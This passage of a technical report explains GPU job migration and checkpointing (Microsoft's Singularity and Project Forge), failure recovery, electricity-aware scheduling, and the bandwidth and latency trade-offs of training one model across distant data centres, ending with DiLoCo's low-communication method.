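T_ideal is the time a job would take on its full number of GPUs without interruption, and T_real is the time it actually takes. Shukla and colleagues describe a Premium tier that guarantees a T_ideal / T_real fraction of 95%, a Standard tier that guarantees 70%, and a Basic tier with no guarantee, though the percentages are only illustrative. A job that would ideally take 100 hours would take at most 100 / 0.95 = 105.3 hours in the Premium tier and 100 / 0.70 = 142.9 hours in the Standard.

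Singularity applies the guarantee to each hour separately, so a Premium job can lose up to three minutes an hour. A Standard job can lose up to 18 minutes, or run on half its GPUs for 36. Users pay only for the GPU time they get.

### What Microsoft tested

Microsoft's engineers tested Singularity on servers with eight V100 GPUs each. They used seven models with between 14 million and 8 billion parameters, and no test had more than 32 workers.

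The device proxy added at most 3% to the time per step. Some models ran slightly faster with it, because the training program could prepare its next request while the proxy handled the last one. Beyond the slowdown from using fewer GPUs, sharing a GPU added less than 3% for most models and about 5% for small ones with very short steps. When the engineers stopped the proxy from skipping duplicate updates, the overhead rose to 18% for two image-recognition models and to between 64% and 163% for four language models.

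Moving a job to the same number of GPUs took between 28 and 141 seconds. The table shows four of the seven models, with all times in seconds.

| Model | Parameters | GPUs | Move at the same size | Of which data transfer | Shrink to half the GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet | 24 million | 16 | 28 | 7 | 31 |
| BERT | 109 million | 16 | 36 | 17 | 45 |
| GPT-2 | 1.8 billion | 32 | 72 | 44 | 122 |
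| Internal Microsoft model | 8 billion | 32 | 141 | 98 | 228 |

These delays are small for jobs that run for hours or days. But with a 95% guarantee, the scheduler could move the largest model only once an hour, because two moves would take nearly five minutes.

Shukla and colleagues also write that Singularity can scale to "hundreds of thousands of GPUs", but this is a design aim. They do not report how busy the fleet was, how the scheduler decides which jobs to move, or how long a move between regions takes.

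They also did not move a job anywhere near the size of a frontier training run. The snapshot of the 8-billion-parameter model contained about 20 bytes of GPU data per parameter. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would have a 20-terabyte snapshot, which would take 27 minutes to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. If 100,000 GPUs stood idle during the transfer, the company would lose 45,000 GPU hours. That might be acceptable once in a run of several weeks, but the company would also need another 100,000 free GPUs to move the job to.

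Migration is much more practical for small jobs, which are by far the most common at Meta. Large jobs can still benefit, because when free GPUs are scattered over many racks, the scheduler can move small jobs to make room for a large one that needs its GPUs close together.

### Is Microsoft using it?

Microsoft has continued to develop Singularity, which was renamed Project Forge, according to ITPro Today's *Microsoft CTO Details Azure Cloud Innovation and Future at Build 2023* (2023). The system pools Microsoft's AI hardware across regions. Users get a "virtual cluster", and their jobs run wherever there is free capacity. Microsoft demonstrated the system's checkpointing in its video series Microsoft Mechanics (2023).

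The technology journalist Simon Bisson reported on a 2024 talk by Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, Azure. According to Bisson, Project Forge can make room for an urgent job by moving a less important one to another region or a different class of accelerator. The 2022 tests did not cover moves between classes of accelerator, since they used only V100s.

In *Sustainable by design* (2024), Microsoft makes the most specific claim about results. It says it has moved its AI training into a single pool under Project Forge. It also says the system, which includes transparent checkpointing, has raised utilisation to 80–90%, compared with 50–60% across the industry in the past.

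Microsoft does not define utilisation but, as with Google's 95%, the figure is probably the share of time that the chips are occupied. Microsoft also compares it with the industry rather than with its own fleet before the change. Some of the improvement could come from putting all jobs in one queue, as Meta did, without moving any of them while they run. Microsoft evidently uses the system widely, but there is no good public measurement of how much of the improvement comes from moving and resizing jobs.

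### Faster snapshots

Researchers have since looked for alternatives to the device proxy. Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues (2025) argue in *CRIUgpu* that intercepting requests slows programs and relies on undocumented details of GPU software that change with each generation.

Their speed results are weak evidence about Singularity because they tested a different tool, Cricket, on a tiny neural network. They found that Cricket's overhead grew rapidly as training went on, but Cricket makes the program wait for data transfers that would normally run in the background, and a tiny network does very little computing between requests. Their objection about maintenance is stronger, because Singularity has to extract hidden information from compiled GPU programs. However, Shukla and colleagues reported that supporting several versions of Nvidia's software and of PyTorch, a popular training library,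 took almost no effort.

CRIUgpu relies instead on functions that Nvidia and AMD have added to their drivers, the software that controls the GPU. Nvidia's driver blocks new requests, waits for current ones to finish, copies the GPU's memory into the server's main memory and releases the GPU. CRIU can then save the program as usual. Since CRIUgpu intercepts nothing, the program runs at full speed between snapshots.

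In a test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a single H100, CRIUgpu took 77 seconds to save the job and 39 seconds to restore it. Writing the data to a hard disk accounted for 47 of the 77 seconds. Saving a small GPT-2 model took 13 seconds on one A100 and 55 seconds on four, because CRIUgpu saved each GPU's copy of the model separately. Singularity would have uploaded the shared weights only once.

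CRIUgpu also could not checkpoint jobs that ran across several servers, which is what a global scheduler needs most, because Nvidia's checkpointing tool did not support the library that GPUs use to communicate between servers. A job had to resume on the same number and type of GPUs, so it could not be resized. According to *Foundry* (2026), Nvidia's driver still could not save memory shared between processes, so it could not be used directly for models that answer requests on several GPUs.

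Saving a job while it keeps running can also reduce the interruption. However, the program may change its data during the copy, leaving a snapshot that mixes old and new values. An operating system can detect such changes in ordinary memory, but GPUs bypass that mechanism for speed. *PARALLELGPUOS* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that predicts which blocks of memory each GPU operation will use and checks its predictions, so it can copy data safely while the program runs. According to *Green Distributed AI Training* (2025), the system, now called PhoenixOS, reduced the pause to less than a second for a model with 13 billion parameters.

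*Green Distributed AI Training* points out that with pauses this short, sending the data between sites becomes the main overhead of a move. Within one cluster, the transfer can be very quick. *MonkeyTree* (2026) describes a system that moves single workers to relieve congested network links. The system sends the data straight to another server's memory instead of through storage, a change that Microsoft was also planning for Singularity. In a test on five servers with one A100 each, sending 12 gigabytes took 1.07 seconds, and preparing the data and managing memory took another nine seconds.

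Moving a job between different kinds of accelerator is at a much earlier stage. *HetGPU* (2025) describes an experiment that moved a large matrix multiplication from an Nvidia H100 to an AMD GPU and then to a Tenstorrent chip. The two moves interrupted the 30-second job for a total of 2.2 seconds. The experiment also moved a small image-recognition model from an H100 to an Intel GPU during training. Both programs ran on one chip at a time, so the experiment involved no communication between workers. If the approach worked for large jobs, it would help with the problem Meta described, that free GPUs are often the wrong type.

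### Recovering from failures

The most important jobs rarely have to give up their GPUs to other jobs, but they fail often. Stoyanov and colleagues note that training of the largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 GPUs was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. *PHOENIX* (2026) cites a run on about 32,000 GPUs with 678 such interruptions, half of them caused by faulty GPU memory, failures in the connections between GPUs and their servers, or stalled communication between workers.

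Saving a job to storage more often reduces the work lost in each failure, but each save can slow training. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of a 504-GPU training cluster, found that the job saved a checkpoint about every 2 hours and 13 minutes and that the GPUs paused briefly each time. If failures happen at random times, each one would destroy a little over an hour's work on average.

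PHOENIX keeps recent copies of the job's state in memory and holds spare servers ready. When a server fails, a spare replaces it without a restart of the whole job. In tests with induced failures, updating the copies added almost no time to each step. AWS's *Release notes* (2026) describe a similar feature, "checkpointless training", which Amazon introduced for its cloud customers in December 2025. It recovers from faults inside the running program.

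Meta's recovery method for 100,000 GPUs also lets a job shrink when a group of GPUs fails and grow again when the group returns. Unlike Singularity, the method needs a training program designed for it. Designing one is reasonable for a run that occupies 100,000 GPUs, but not for the thousands of small experiments Singularity was meant to handle.

### Following cheap and clean power

A company that can pause, slow and move jobs can also adjust its electricity use to prices, the local grid's carbon emissions, or the grid's spare capacity. *Optimal Scheduling of Multi-Site AI Data Centers in Day-Ahead Markets* (Zhou and Cavraro, 2026) calculates how much this could save on electricity. It simulates a fleet of 210,000 GPUs at three sites in California, using actual hourly prices for all of 2025.

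The fleet does three kinds of work:

- **Large training runs** occupy 26% of the GPUs. They last for days or weeks and have to stay at their site.
- **Short jobs**, such as evaluating models or processing data, need 19% of the fleet's capacity. They have to finish within 6, 12 or 24 hours, and can run at any site.
- **Inference**, which means running trained models to answer users' requests, cannot wait, but another site can answer the requests.

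Each day, a linear program chooses how many GPUs work on each job, at which site, in which hour and at what power. A linear program is a calculation that finds the lowest possible value of a sum within a set of limits. Here the main part of the sum is the electricity bill:

bill = Σ (price at site i in hour t) × (energy used at site i in hour t)

The program adds penalties for unfinished work and small penalties for moving jobs or requests between sites. Its constraints include the deadlines and the number of GPUs at each site.

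In the simulation, electricity costs fell by 6.3%, from $65.3 million to $61.2 million a year, for the same amount of work. Zhou and Cavraro measured each source of the saving by giving the scheduler one new ability at a time. Running GPUs more efficiently saved 3.8%, choosing cheaper hours saved 2.3%, and moving work between sites saved only 0.2%.

The efficiency gain comes from limiting the GPUs' power, which reduces their speed by a smaller proportion than their power use. In the model, a GPU answering requests at full speed adds 620 watts to the server's idle consumption. At the lowest power limit, it adds 452 watts and does 81% as much work, so each request takes about 10% less of this additional energy. But the company needs 23% more GPUs to handle the same number of requests. The simulated fleet has room for this because about a quarter of its GPUs are free. A fleet with 98% of its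 GPUs allocated, like Meta's, would have to displace other jobs.

Waiting for cheap electricity saves little because electricity costs so much less than the GPUs. Zhou and Cavraro put the electricity cost of an hour of training on one GPU at about $0.03, while renting an H100 for an hour costs about $2. Even if electricity became free an hour later, leaving the GPU idle until then would cost far more than it saved. The scheduler therefore never postpones training runs, and it shifts short jobs only when there are GPUs to spare. Averaged over the whole fleet, this saves about $19 per GPU a year, or roughly 0.1% of the cost of renting one all year.

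Moving work between sites had little effect partly because all three sites belong to the same electricity market, where prices usually rise and fall together. On 7 April, prices fell below zero in Los Angeles and San Diego but stayed positive in Silicon Valley, and moving work saved 2.1%. Such price differences could occur more often between sites in different markets. However, the simulation gives the scheduler each day's workload in advance, which a real scheduler would have to predict.

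Schedulers can account for carbon emissions in much the same way. *DCcluster-Opt* (Guillen-Perez, Naug and colleagues, 2025) provides a simulator for testing such schedulers with real data on weather, electricity prices and emissions. Every 15 minutes, a scheduler sends each waiting job to one of several data centres or postpones it. The simulator then scores the outcome on cost, emissions and missed deadlines, and counts the energy needed to send the job's data to another data centre. Its jobs come from a 2020 record of an Alibaba cluster with about 6,500 GPUs, so it poorly represents the training of today's large language models.

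There have also been trials on real hardware. Zhou and Cavraro cite one in Phoenix, Arizona, where operators kept a GPU cluster's power 25% below normal for three hours during peak grid demand. In a later trial in London, a cluster cut its power by up to 40% and followed requests for reductions lasting up to 10 hours. Each trial involved a single cluster, so the results are evidence that work can be slowed or paused, but not that it can be moved between regions.

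A whole fleet may be less flexible than these clusters. Zhou and Cavraro cite an analysis of 155,410 GPUs, apparently the Alibaba fleet described earlier, in which the jobs that could be slowed or delayed used about 6% of the data centres' power on average.

For a company that cannot get enough power at one site, even a little flexibility could be worth much more than a 6% saving on electricity if it leads to an earlier grid connection. Researchers at Duke University estimated that the US grid could take on about 100 gigawatts of new large users if those users cut their annual consumption by about 0.5% of the maximum, which is equivalent to shutting down completely for 44 hours a year.

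## Can one training job run in step across distant buildings?

A company with flexible power use may get a grid connection sooner, but the size of the connection still limits how many accelerators one site can run. Microsoft says a full rack of 72 GPUs at its Fairwater sites draws about 140 kilowatts. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs need 194 megawatts and a million need 1.9 gigawatts, excluding cooling.

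Meta wants to run jobs on millions of GPUs, but Li and colleagues write that power-grid limits prevent even hundreds of thousands from working together at one location. Microsoft plans to put hundreds of thousands of GPUs at each Fairwater site, though it expects the largest jobs to outgrow a single facility. Google Cloud spreads AI work over several campuses for the same reason, and NVIDIA has added training across data centres to its NeMo software.

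Companies normally train large models in step, or synchronously, so a job split between two distant sites has to exchange data between them at every training step. The slowdown depends on how much data the sites exchange and how often GPUs have to wait for it.

### What has to cross the link

Suppose a company splits a job between two sites using data parallelism, so that each site has complete copies of the model. The model has 100 billion parameters and the gradient takes up 2 bytes for each, or 200 gigabytes in all. Each site adds up the gradients from its own copies and sends the total to the other site. If a step takes 10 seconds, the link has to carry

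200 gigabytes × 8 bits per byte / 10 seconds = 160 gigabits per second (Gbit/s)

in each direction.

In practice the job needs a faster link than this, because the gradient only becomes available during the backward pass, which leaves less than 10 seconds to send it. If the job ran one ring all-reduce through all its copies, without first adding up the gradients at each site, the link would have to carry almost twice as much data. A model with a trillion parameters needs ten times the bandwidth for the same step time.

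Most links between data centres can carry a few hundred gigabits to a few terabits per second, according to *Improving training time and GPU utilization in geo-distributed language model training* (Palak, Reddy and colleagues, 2024). The exchange could fill much of an ordinary link, which also has to carry other traffic. A company can get enough bandwidth by building dedicated links.

Delay is a separate problem, and more bandwidth does not reduce it. Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles (1,127 kilometres) apart, according to GeekWire. Light takes 5.6 milliseconds to travel that distance in fibre, and longer in practice because real cables follow a longer route. One round trip of about 11 milliseconds hardly matters, since it is 0.1% of a 10-second step. But if GPUs had to wait for 500 one-way messages in sequence, the delays would add 2.8 seconds to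 the step. A job over a long link should therefore send its data in a few large exchanges and keep computing while the data travels.

### Google's multi-site training

Google was already training a leading model, Gemini, across data centres in 2023. Part of the software came from *Pathways* (2022), which describes a system for sharing accelerators more flexibly between jobs. According to *Gemini*, Google's report on its first Gemini models, this system lets a single program direct an entire training run. Gemini's training was synchronous. The word "asynchronous" in the full title of *Pathways* refers to how the software hands out work.

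For Gemini Ultra, the largest of these models, Google combined "superpods" of TPUs in several data centres. Each superpod had 4,096 chips and held one copy of the model, according to Lockwood in *Multicluster training*. Google divided the model's arithmetic among the chips within each superpod and used data parallelism between superpods, so the slower links between them carried only the data exchanged between copies.

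Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, confirmed in DCD's *Training Gemini* that the run used several sites and several clusters at each, but he would not say how many. According to Google's report, the network had enough bandwidth and low enough delays for synchronous training. It is hard to judge how difficult the task was without knowing the distances between sites or the slowdown compared with a single site.

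Google DeepMind (2026) later wrote that communication delays made data parallelism "impractical at global scale". The company was presenting its own alternative, in which sites synchronise rarely, so it had a reason to stress the problem. Still, the statement is consistent with Gemini's training if Google used sites that were fairly close together or had unusually good connections.

### Meta's jobs across neighbouring buildings

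Meta has published much more detail. It trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 in several. Li and colleagues describe how Meta has run jobs of this size since then.

These jobs use a variant called fully sharded data parallelism. Each GPU keeps only a share of each layer's weights and collects the rest from other GPUs shortly before it needs them. The job therefore makes two exchanges for each layer, one to collect weights and one to combine gradients.

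The network can deliver the weights for the next layer while the GPUs work on the current one, and gradients can also travel during computation. The GPUs wait for the full duration of an exchange only at the first layer, which is why Meta uses data parallelism across the links between buildings.

Those links carry 11.3% of the job's traffic. Within a building, 99% of messages arrive in at most 40 microseconds, and between buildings in at most 85. Light travels 17 kilometres through fibre in 85 microseconds, so the buildings must be fairly close together. Switches mark fewer than 0.01% of the packets between buildings as delayed by heavy traffic, so congestion is rare.

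Li and colleagues report high GPU utilisation and a stable network, but give no utilisation figure and no comparison with an equally large job in a single building. Meta's experience is good evidence that a job can run in step on 100,000 GPUs within one region. It does not show how much the job slows down from being split between buildings, or whether the method works over hundreds of kilometres.

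### Data or pipeline parallelism on the longest links

Over the longest links, a company could use pipeline parallelism instead of data parallelism, placing the first half of the model's layers in one building and the second half in another. Li and colleagues estimate the traffic for both methods.

A pipeline divides each batch into microbatches, so that different stages can work on different ones at the same time. Each stage holds one or more chunks, which are groups of successive layers. For every microbatch, a chunk sends its results on to the next chunk and later receives a gradient back. Each GPU then exchanges about

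2 × (H / TP) × (S / CP) × m

numbers. H is the width of the model, meaning how many numbers represent each token (a piece of text). S is the number of tokens in a sequence, and m is the number of sequences in a microbatch. TP is the number of GPUs that share each layer, and CP is the number that share each sequence.

With data parallelism, the job exchanges weights and gradients. For each layer, this comes to about

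(4H² + 3HF) / TP

numbers per GPU in a dense model, which is one where every token passes through all the weights. F is the width of the layer's feed-forward part, the part that processes each token separately. The expression in brackets is simply the approximate number of weights in the layer, so it stays the same however much text the job processes in a step.

For a dense model with 80 layers, H = 8,192 and F = 28,672, trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens, the second formula gives 973 million numbers per layer, summed over the GPUs that share the layer, or 78 billion for the model. A microbatch of one sequence sends 134 million numbers across a pipeline boundary, so a pipeline that crosses between buildings once reaches the same total after 580 microbatches. Counting the exchanges of weights and gradients separately doubles this threshold to 1,160, which a job with 128 copies of the model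 reaches with about nine microbatches per copy. A pipeline usually needs at least as many microbatches as stages to keep every stage busy, so with 16 stages, data parallelism would send less.

Mixture-of-experts models can reverse this result. Their formula for data parallelism is

(4H² + 3H × Fₑ × E / EP) / TP

where E is the number of experts in a layer, Fₑ is the width of each expert, and EP is the number of GPUs that share the experts. Doubling the number of experts almost doubles the weights and gradients to exchange, because the experts usually contain most of the weights. The pipeline's messages stay the same size, since the result for each token is still H numbers wide.

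Li and colleagues tested the dense case with a 17-billion-parameter model on 64 H100 GPUs in one research cluster, using software to limit the bandwidth between two simulated buildings. Data parallelism and pipeline parallelism performed similarly up to an oversubscription ratio of 1:4, but at 1:16 data parallelism was 28% faster. This test used 44 microbatches. With 22, the difference disappeared, and with fewer still, pipeline parallelism was faster.

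A mixture-of-experts model with 40 billion parameters was also tested on 128 H100s in real, separate clusters. With 128 experts and a ratio of 1:16, pipeline parallelism was 49% faster. It was faster only at ratios beyond 1:4. The ratios of Meta's current links between buildings start at about 1:3, which may explain why Meta uses data parallelism between them even for mixture-of-experts jobs.

### The case for pipelines between regions

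Most earlier research on training across regions recommends pipeline parallelism for the long links. Palak and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, reason that a pipeline's communication becomes easier to hide as models grow. The data in each message grows in proportion to the model's width, while the arithmetic in each layer grows mostly with the square of the width. With a wider model, the GPUs therefore have more computing to do while a message travels. An all-reduce, on the other hand, grows with the number of parameters, and Palak and colleagues assume that GPUs have to wait for it. They calculate its duration as

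time = 4P(N − 1) / (N × B)

where P is the number of parameters, N is the number of workers in the ring and B is the bandwidth in bytes per second. The 4 comes from 2 bytes per number and two trips around the ring. For the earlier example of 100 billion parameters and two sites, the exchange takes 10 seconds at 160 Gbit/s. At 5 Gbit/s, the most that Palak and colleagues could get between two rented machines in different regions, it takes 320 seconds. A large job could use many pairs of machines at once, and 32 pairs would provide 160 Gbit/s if the link had room for them.

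Their first experiment split six A100 GPUs among three simulated sites, with artificial delays between the sites. At a delay of 40 milliseconds, each step of a data-parallel job took more than 15 times as long as it did in one data centre. A pipeline-parallel job also slowed sharply, though less.

Much of the slowdown came from a flaw in PyTorch, which sent everything between two machines over one ordinary internet (TCP) connection. Such a connection slows down with distance because the sender has to wait for confirmation that data has arrived. One connection carried 1.2 Gbit/s at a delay of 10 milliseconds and only 0.3 Gbit/s at 40 milliseconds. Opening several connections at once raised the speed to 5 Gbit/s regardless of distance.

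Palak and colleagues built a system called Atlas that does this and also coordinates the pipelines. Suppose two pipelines each have 5 Gbit/s to the next site. Normally both send their results at the same time and take two seconds. Under Atlas, the first pipeline passes half its data to the second's machine over the fast local network, and both machines then send that data, so it arrives after one second. The second pipeline's data still arrives after two seconds, as it would have without Atlas, but the first pipeline's GPUs at the next site can start work a second sooner.

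On 12 A100s, Atlas was up to 17 times as fast as existing software that used a single connection. When the existing software could also open several connections, Atlas was at most 1.82 times as fast, which is a better measure of what the coordination adds. The GPUs were still busy only about 45% of the time. The researchers filled most of the gaps by processing users' prompts for small models that were already trained, which raised the figure to about 94%.

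They also simulated when a second site is worth using. With 600 GPUs at one site, adding 60 at another brought no benefit, because sending data over the long link made each step about 11% longer. Adding equally large sites worked much better. In the best case, five sites with 600 GPUs each trained 4.7 times as fast as one.

*Sailor* (Strati, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different shortage, that of GPUs within a single cloud zone. The researchers, most of them at ETH Zurich, waited seven hours for eight A100s in one Google Cloud zone, and in a second zone they did not get all eight during the eight-hour test. Their software, Sailor, searches for the best way to divide a job across whatever GPUs are available, including those of different types and in different regions.

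In a simulation with two Google Cloud regions, a 350-million-parameter model trained 5.9 times as fast under Sailor's plans as under those of DTFM, an earlier planning program. To speed up its search, Sailor always keeps data parallelism inside a region, a rule based on earlier findings about slow links. The result therefore doesn't show that pipeline parallelism works better than data parallelism between regions. The model was also far smaller than those that need several sites.

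Pipelines need a reasonably fast link too. *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (Zhang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model whose GPUs take 50 milliseconds to process each microbatch and then send 30 megabytes. At 200 megabits per second, sending takes 1,200 milliseconds, and the GPUs sit idle about 96% of the time. To send the data within 50 milliseconds, each connection needs 4.8 gigabits per second.

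Meta's results differ from those of Palak and colleagues, who also tested dense models, largely because their jobs were set up differently. Palak and colleagues ran their pipelines with 4 and 16 microbatches, and Li and colleagues also found pipelines faster with so few. Meta's production jobs use far more microbatches and overlap most of the data-parallel exchange with computation. The best choice between pipeline and data parallelism therefore depends on the job as well as the distance.

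### Tests and simulations of longer distances

To study longer links, Meta built a testbed from several clusters of H100 GPUs, connected by spools of up to 500 kilometres of fibre. The engineers could lower the bandwidth between two clusters by switching off some of the 48 links between them. Switching off 44, for instance, produced a ratio of 1:16.

They used the longest fibres to time messages between two GPUs and all-reduces among 16. The time mostly increased in proportion to the distance, though all-reduces of 2 gigabytes needed manual tuning beyond 100 kilometres. Large messages made much better use of the link. If a GPU waits for each message to arrive before sending the next,

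maximum speed = message size / delay

Over 500 kilometres, the delay is 2.5 milliseconds, so data sent in 8-megabyte messages cannot move faster than 3.2 gigabytes per second, however fast the link is. Data sent in 256-megabyte messages could in principle move 32 times as fast.

These tests measured only communication. Li and colleagues used a simulator to estimate the effect of long delays on whole training jobs. The simulator tracks individual packets, the small pieces into which a network divides data. They modelled delays of up to 2 milliseconds, equivalent to 400 kilometres of fibre.

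In a simulation of Meta's 100,000-GPU job with a dense model and no packet loss, raising the delay between buildings from 50 to 1,000 microseconds made each step 7% longer with data parallelism and 10% longer with pipeline parallelism. When the network lost one packet in 5,000, the same increase in delay made steps 30% longer with data parallelism and 93% longer with pipeline parallelism.

Lost packets do so much harm because the sender learns of a loss only after a round trip, and the standard protocol then resends the missing packet and everything after it. A pipeline suffers more because it sends many separate messages that GPUs are waiting for. Meta found that packet loss between its regions is more than 20 times as high as within a building. Li and colleagues suggest sending extra data in advance, so that the receiver can reconstruct a missing packet without asking for it.

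Long delays can also spoil methods that work well over short distances. Within a region, spreading packets over many routes helps avoid congestion, but the packets arrive out of order and the network card has to keep track of them. One Nvidia card can track only 2 megabytes of data in transit per connection. With a delay of 1 millisecond, this limits the connection to 16 Gbit/s, and over 700 miles the limit would be just under 3 Gbit/s. A job can open more connections, but each one uses memory on the card.

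How the job arranges its data-parallel exchange also affects its speed. In the test with 64 GPUs, the engineers tried summing gradients within each building first, so that only one member of each group used the long link. At a ratio of 1:16, this made steps 7% faster than the usual fully sharded method. At lower ratios it was slightly slower, because it uses more GPU memory, which forced the engineers to use smaller microbatches.

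In the simulation, the job with 1,024 copies of the model had 62 data-parallel exchanges in every step, each passing small portions of data around a ring of 1,024 GPUs. At a delay of 1 millisecond, waiting took up most of each exchange, and the steps became much longer than with pipeline parallelism. Data parallelism over a long link works best with few, large exchanges, so a design that performs well between neighbouring buildings may perform badly between regions.

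### How much better planning can help

So many choices interact that engineers can hardly find the best settings by hand. A 100-layer model can be divided into 20 pipeline stages in trillions of ways. Li and colleagues wrote a program, ScaleAcross Explorer, that estimates the step time for a random sample of settings, keeps the 1,000 fastest and tries 100 variations of each.

The program chooses the kinds of parallelism, the size of the chunks and the order of work in the pipeline. For example, Meta's usual pipeline schedule passes data from the last stage back to the first stage several times per microbatch. If these stages are in different buildings, every return trip uses the long link. An alternative schedule works through the stages in order and then in reverse, which avoids these trips but requires slightly more computing. It became faster than the usual schedule on the most oversubscribed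 links.

The table gives the reduction in step time across the bandwidth ratios tested, and in the simulation also across delays.

| Test | GPUs | Baseline | Reduction in step time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts model, clusters 10 km apart | 128 | Meta's production settings | 9–54% |
| Same test | 128 | Sailor's settings | 23–38% |
| Dense model, imaginary buildings | 64 | Meta's production settings | 0–65% |
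| Same test | 64 | Sailor's settings | 16–26% |
| Simulation of a production job | 100,000 | Meta's production settings | 1–8% |

The largest reduction, 65%, made the job 2.8 times as fast, but it came from a small test with a highly oversubscribed link and a small batch. The production settings suited that test poorly because pipeline parallelism was the better choice for the long link. For the 100,000-GPU job, Meta's engineers had already made the right choice, so the program could save time only by using fewer pipeline stages within each building. That benefit shrank to 1% at a delay of 1 millisecond.

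The comparison with Sailor is also weak evidence about pipelines between regions in general. Sailor's plans were slower than Meta's production settings in most of the mixture-of-experts tests because Sailor does not support dividing stages into chunks, which Meta does to keep GPUs busy.

### Microsoft's Fairwater sites

Microsoft made the boldest claim about distance in November 2025, when it announced that it had connected its new Fairwater data centre in Atlanta to the one in Wisconsin and that the sites could work together on a single training job. It says it chose distant locations because of the available land and power.

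The connection is part of the AI WAN (wide-area network), an optical fibre network that Microsoft reserves for AI work. Microsoft says it added 120,000 miles of fibre in a year, some of it new and some already owned, increasing its total by more than a quarter. The mileage does not measure the network's speed, because a cable contains many fibres and the capacity of each depends on the equipment at its ends. Microsoft gives the bandwidth for each GPU within a site (800 Gbit/s) but not the bandwidth between Wisconsin and Atlanta.

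Microsoft says the AI WAN carries initial model training, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from scores for its attempts), evaluation, and the production of artificial training data. The network's users include OpenAI and Microsoft's own model developers. A busy link between the sites would not prove that they train one model synchronously, because one site could, for example, be producing training data for a model at the other.

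Microsoft clearly means synchronous training, since Mark Russinovich stresses in the announcement that one slow part holds up all the GPUs. But he describes training across regions as a future need, saying "nobody's really run into that problem yet" because no one had reached the necessary scale.

The Wisconsin site was also unfinished at the time. Microsoft completed its first data centre there in June 2026, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026). The site now runs hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips and is connected to the Atlanta site, according to ServerNews' *ЦОД проекта Fairwater заработал в Висконсине*.

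A synchronous job over both sites looks feasible in theory. A trillion-parameter model with 20-second steps would need at least 800 Gbit/s in each direction, the same as a single GPU's connection within a Fairwater site, and a dedicated fibre network can provide that. The delay would matter little if each site added up its gradients before exchanging them and the exchange overlapped with computing. Packet loss is harder to judge because Microsoft has not said how often it occurs on this route. Microsoft also hopes to train models with hundreds of trillions of parameters, which would be far more demanding. A dense model with 100 trillion parameters has a 200-terabyte gradient, which would take more than four minutes to send at 6 Tbit/s.

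There appears to be no public measurement of one synchronous job running across both sites. Microsoft says that connected sites can finish jobs in weeks that would otherwise take months, but using more GPUs would account for much of that speedup. A useful test would run the same job on the same number of GPUs, first at one site and then split between the two, and compare the time per step.

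## Can distant sites train one model while communicating rarely?

In DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a method developed by researchers at Google, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. This needs far less bandwidth than combining them after every step, but the updates to the model differ from those in ordinary training, so the finished model may be worse.

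### How DiLoCo works

All M sites start a round with the same weights, θ.

1. Each site copies θ and trains the copy on its own share of the data for H steps. It uses an ordinary training method, the inner optimiser. Site m ends up with weights θₘ.
2. The site subtracts its new weights from the old ones: Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
3. The sites average these differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M.
4. An outer optimiser treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses it to update θ. Every site starts the next round from the result.

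If the outer optimiser simply subtracted Δ, the new θ would be the average of the sites' weights. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which also carries forward some of the movement from earlier rounds:

v ← μv + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv)

Here v is a running total of past differences, μ sets how much of that total is kept each round, and η is the outer learning rate. Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The average difference is 0.08, so plain averaging would give 0.92. With μ = 0.9, η = 0.7 and no earlier rounds, the outer optimiser moves the weight further, to 1.00 − 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.9 × 0.08) ≈ 0.894.

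In the earlier example, two sites training a 100-billion-parameter model in step needed a 160 Gbit/s link. The differences are the same size as a gradient, 200 gigabytes. With H = 100, the sites exchange them every 1,000 seconds instead of every 10, so average traffic falls to 160 / 100 = 1.6 Gbit/s.

A 1.6 Gbit/s link would still be too slow for the basic method. The exchange would take 1,000 seconds, and if the sites waited for it, their chips would be idle half the time. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) simulated this problem for a 405-billion-parameter model in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. With H = 100, the bandwidth needed to keep the chips computing half the time fell from 127 to 2 Gbit/s. The bandwidth needed to keep them computing 95% of the time fell by a smaller factor, from 324 to 34 Gbit/s.

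In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) first tested the method on models with up to 400 million parameters. In their main test, eight workers that synchronised every 500 steps reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for synchronous training with the same data and compute.

### Sending the model in pieces

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) describes three changes to avoid the long wait. The sites exchange a few layers at a time, which spreads the traffic over the whole round. They keep training during each exchange, and blend the result into their own weights when it arrives. They also compress each number they exchange to 4 bits. In the example, compressing from 16 bits to 4 would cut the average traffic from 1.6 to 0.4 Gbit/s.

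For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 25 billion tokens, this reduced the data exchanged from 441 terabytes to 1.1. The loss (the prediction error that training is meant to reduce) was practically the same, at 2.66 versus 2.67 for ordinary training. However, the main tests used only two copies of the model, which is the easiest case.

### What is lost when copies drift apart

In ordinary training, all gradients in a step are computed at the same weights. In DiLoCo, the sites train on different data, so their copies drift apart, and by the end of a round they are computing gradients at different weights. The average of their changes may then be a poor update to the shared model. A larger H gives the copies more time to drift, which makes the results worse, according to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026).

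Splitting a fixed amount of training among more sites also tends to reduce quality. In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) point out that part of this loss arises in the first step, before the copies have drifted apart. Modern inner optimisers rescale gradients, and rescaling before averaging gives a different result from rescaling afterwards.

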